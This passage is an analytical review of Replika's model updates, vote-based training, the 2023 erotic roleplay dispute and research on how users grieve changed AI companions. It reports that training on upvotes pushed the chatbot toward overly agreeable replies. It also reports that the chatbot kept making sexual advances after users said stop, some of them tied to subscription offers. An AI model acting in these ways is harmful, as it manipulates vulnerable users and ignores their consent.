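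Luka was also building a better measure of quality than the thumbs up. Users would choose what they wanted from a conversation, such as feeling less lonely, and report afterward whether they got it and which messages helped. Comparing these reports between models would be a good test of the two views. The public evidence is less direct, and most of it comes from what people wrote on Reddit and in app-store reviews when Replika changed.

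### What upvotes did to the replies

Luka has acknowledged that training on users' votes made Replika's replies too short and can favor likable replies, which in a companion means agreeing too readily with the user.

A mild preference is enough to cause this. Suppose a model writes short and long replies equally often, and users upvote 60 percent of the short ones and 40 percent of the long ones. If the company trains the next version only on upvoted replies, 60 percent of its examples are short. If each new version copies the mix it was trained on, the odds of a short reply after *n* rounds are

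(0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ.

After three rounds the odds are about 3.4 to 1, so 77 percent of the replies are short. The same thing happens if users upvote agreement slightly more often than disagreement.

Votes also came from people who wanted different things. Kuyda estimated that about 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner. If Luka pooled everyone's votes, those users' upvotes for flirtatious messages could have trained the shared model to flirt with people who only wanted a friend.

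Luka changed how it trained its models when it introduced the larger ones, so users who preferred the longer replies in 2023 may have been responding to the training rather than the models' size.

### Complaints of sexual harassment

Some users complained that the chatbot went beyond flirting and sexually harassed them. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play store, covering September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and long reviews and used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human reviewers rejected 240 and kept 800, or 2.3 percent of the negative reviews. They checked only the flagged reviews, so they would have missed any complaints the model did not flag.

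In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described a chatbot that kept making sexual advances after they objected. Another 106 mentioned unwanted photos or requests for photos, and 93 described advances that led to a subscription offer. In 85 reviews, safety features failed, and the advances continued after users had repeatedly downvoted messages, typed "stop" or set the relationship to friend or sibling.

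Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that Luka's move from GPT-3 to a "less constrained" in-house model may have contributed to a rise in these complaints. Their only evidence is the timing, which is weak evidence because complaints began in 2017, when most of Replika's messages were scripted, and also increased after Luka adopted GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Such complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of a month's reviews, almost two years after Luka dropped GPT-3. The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023, and its timeline indicates December 2022. Luka began letting female avatars send erotic selfies in September 2022 and male avatars in December 2022. The complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. Luka's choice of features and filters explains this pattern better than the size of its model does.

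### The erotic roleplay dispute

On 2 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority issued an order against Luka, citing risks to minors. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide, without warning. Replikas that had engaged in it now gave replies such as "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

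Kuyda said the limits were Luka's own choice and denied that anyone had pressured the company. She said on The Cognitive Revolution that Luka wanted to offer romance without going "too far", and that finding the right guardrails had taken time. Above all, she did not want to be responsible for someone feeling much worse and doing something bad after talking to Replika. Luka acted within days of the Italian order, so the order probably played some part, though it covered only data from Italy and doesn't explain why the filters applied worldwide.

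On 24 March, Luka let users return to their earlier Replikas, including erotic roleplay, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, using language models to classify their tone and emotion. The number of posts rose from 93 a day before 3 February to 374 a day afterward, and the share that were negative rose from about 25 percent to 38 percent. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 of the posts classified as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40, to losing it altogether.

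The researchers compared this with two other periods. The share of negative posts had hardly changed around the same date in 2022, and it fell slightly after Luka released Ask Replika in June 2023. Ask Replika ran in Advanced AI mode, so there was no backlash when the larger model came as an optional tool that did not change users' companions.

The filters make it hard to judge the new models from users' reactions. Within seven weeks, Luka imposed the filters, tested GPT-3 with new users, prepared or launched Advanced AI mode, and partly restored erotic roleplay. Someone who found Replika cold in March could have been reacting to a new model, a filter, or both. A filter can make even an unchanged model seem worse, because the app has to send a weaker reply when the filter rejects the best candidate.

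Even users who had never had erotic roleplay, a paid feature, complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed. The filters may have blocked more than sex, or these users may have noticed a different model. The outcry probably had little to do with the models, because it began while Luka was still testing its upgrade.

PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* describes a small survey, mostly of men, in which many respondents blamed the developers for the filter and saw their Replika as a fellow victim. One recalled it as a time to be there for his or her Replika. The filter made the product worse, but it could strengthen these users' bond with the chatbot.

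### Post-update blues

Replika users called the experience of finding their companion changed after an update "post-update blues". Ma, Mei and Su found the term while researching their 2023 paper, *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, in a random sample of 120 posts from Replika's main Reddit forum, with 2,917 comments by 462 users. The three researchers each coded the same 20 posts, agreed on themes and then divided up the other 100.

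Users reported that after updates their Replikas spoke differently, forgot things and became emotionally distant for a few hours to a couple of months. Some users called their Replikas "lobotomized". One user, whose Replika now gave only very short answers, felt silly for grieving but wanted him back.

Forum users often said that the AI needed time to adjust to new data, and advised each other to keep talking and voting as usual until it recovered. A language model doesn't normally adjust this way, because its parameters stay fixed between training runs. But the advice could still work, because the model continues the recent conversation, and a user who brings back old stories and familiar phrases gives it text that sounds more like the old Replika. Luka may also have fixed faults in the meantime, and users may have got used to the change.

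The study shows that people noticed updates and some grieved over them. It doesn't say how many users felt low after an update, and it can't show whether a larger model made those feelings better or worse. Ma and colleagues describe Replika as powered by GPT-3 as of February 2023, but according to Kuyda, other companies' models handled only a minority of conversations then. Most of the complaints are therefore probably about Luka's own models.

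The same sample contains a lot of praise. Users valued having someone to talk to at three or four in the morning, and some felt more confident with other people after practising on Replika. Their complaints about forgetfulness are the clearest argument for a better model. One user compared Replika to Dory, the forgetful fish from *Finding Nemo*, and others said it got their names wrong. A model with a longer context can use more of a conversation, but it still needs a separate memory for what the user said last month.

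### When an improvement feels like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled what changed, avoiding the confusion of February 2023. They asked companion app users to imagine an update and rate their reactions on 100-point scales. One experiment, with 302 participants, tested improvements. In one version, the companion understood emotional context better and stayed on topic. In another, it could talk with more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them.

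| Imagined update | Feeling that the original companion was gone | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks with and loves many users at once | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both updated companions were more capable than the original. But the second updated companion caused nearly three times as much mourning as no change, because the improvement damaged the relationship.

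The update that improved language understanding was closer to what Luka was selling in 2023. It caused only slightly more mourning than no change, but it left participants much less sure that they still had the same companion. Participants were only imagining an update described in a sentence or two, and a real one might please them more after a week of good conversations. Even so, the result explains how users could accept that a new model was better and still miss the old one.

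Another of the experiments, with 320 participants, tested whether the option to return to the old version would reduce mourning. When an imagined update made the companion cold, mourning averaged 51 points without the option and 39 with it. This supports Luka's decision to restore earlier Replikas and, later, to keep an old model running for users who refused to switch. The option did not remove the harm, since mourning averaged only 8 points after an update that changed nothing. Adding the option to that update raised mourning to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

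OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 is a real-world example of a model change without a sudden ban on erotic roleplay. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a newer study by De Freitas and colleagues, which compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this change and the 2023 change to Replika. Negative posts rose from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum and from 13 to 38 percent on Replika's. The earlier study had a higher starting figure for Replika, so the size of the rise depends on how researchers classify the posts. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, but many users found it colder than the old model. De Freitas warned that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users with stronger reactions than most.

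### Did complaints fade as models improved?

If better models made better companions, complaints about the chatbots' behavior should have become less common over the years. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) provides some evidence that they did. The study used keyword and language-pattern filters to find Reddit posts by people who described their own romantic relationships with AI companions, then used software to group 3,292 posts from 2017 to 2025 by topic. Most came from forums about Replika and its competitor Character.AI.

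Technical problems accounted for 31 percent of the posts, and rules and moderation for 26 percent. Another 20 percent described bad behavior by the chatbot, such as incoherent replies, forgetting and unwanted sexual advances. Only 6 percent mainly expressed love and satisfaction.

The odds that a post was about bad behavior fell by 41 percent a year. Improving models could explain this decline, but so could an increase in posts about other topics, because the odds reflect each topic's share of all posts. The odds that a post was about rules and moderation rose by 36 percent a year, and the odds that it was about technical problems rose by 19 percent. The mix of apps also changed. In 2017 all the posts came from a Replika forum, but by 2024 they came from 15 forums.

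Affectionate posts also became relatively less common, with their odds falling by 30 percent a year. Happy users have less reason to ask a forum for help, so this decline doesn't show that people loved their companions less. But the study contains no evidence that better models made users more content with the companies that run them.

The company's power over the companion is also central to a study that the Russian press reported in November 2026. Anna Kuletskaya's radio column for Kommersant, *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on demand", 2026), mentions an analysis of more than 1,000 Replika discussions and a survey of 600 Americans, but doesn't name the researchers. The journal and figures match *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026), which is based on an analysis of 1,131 posts and a survey of 610 people.

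In a survey by Abboud and colleagues, a companion's perceived warmth and availability were associated with greater well-being. Its perceived emotional abilities and the company's perceived control over it were associated with a stronger sense of unequal power, which made users feel more vulnerable. A larger model may therefore make a companion more convincing but also make its user feel more vulnerable. However, the survey did not compare models.

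### Paying for better replies

None of these studies separates Advanced AI mode from ordinary Replika chat, so they can't show whether subscribers thought the mode's messages were worth paying for. The nearest evidence concerns subscriptions in general. Chang and colleagues found users asking whether a paid tier would bring back the intimacy they had lost, and many were disappointed when it didn't. One Replika Pro subscriber, who called the chatbot "my wife", still found it repetitive and forgetful and wanted something more advanced. This is a single anecdote, and the post may not be about Advanced AI mode.

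The experiments suggest that Luka's toggle should have made the change easier to accept, because users could go back to the familiar model whenever they liked. But advanced messages were limited, so anyone who chatted a lot had to switch between two models. A companion that remembered more and wrote longer replies for only part of the day might have seemed like two different people. Under Luka's earlier, gentler limit, a Replika became "tired" after 50 messages and the user stopped earning points, but the conversation could continue as before.

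In August 2025, after the protests over GPT-4o, Kuyda said that Replika's biggest jumps in model quality had caused its biggest user revolts, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with her. She had seen internal data that outside researchers lack, and the experiments make her claim plausible. But the revolt of February 2023 is a poor example, because it began when Luka removed erotic roleplay, before most users had received a larger model.
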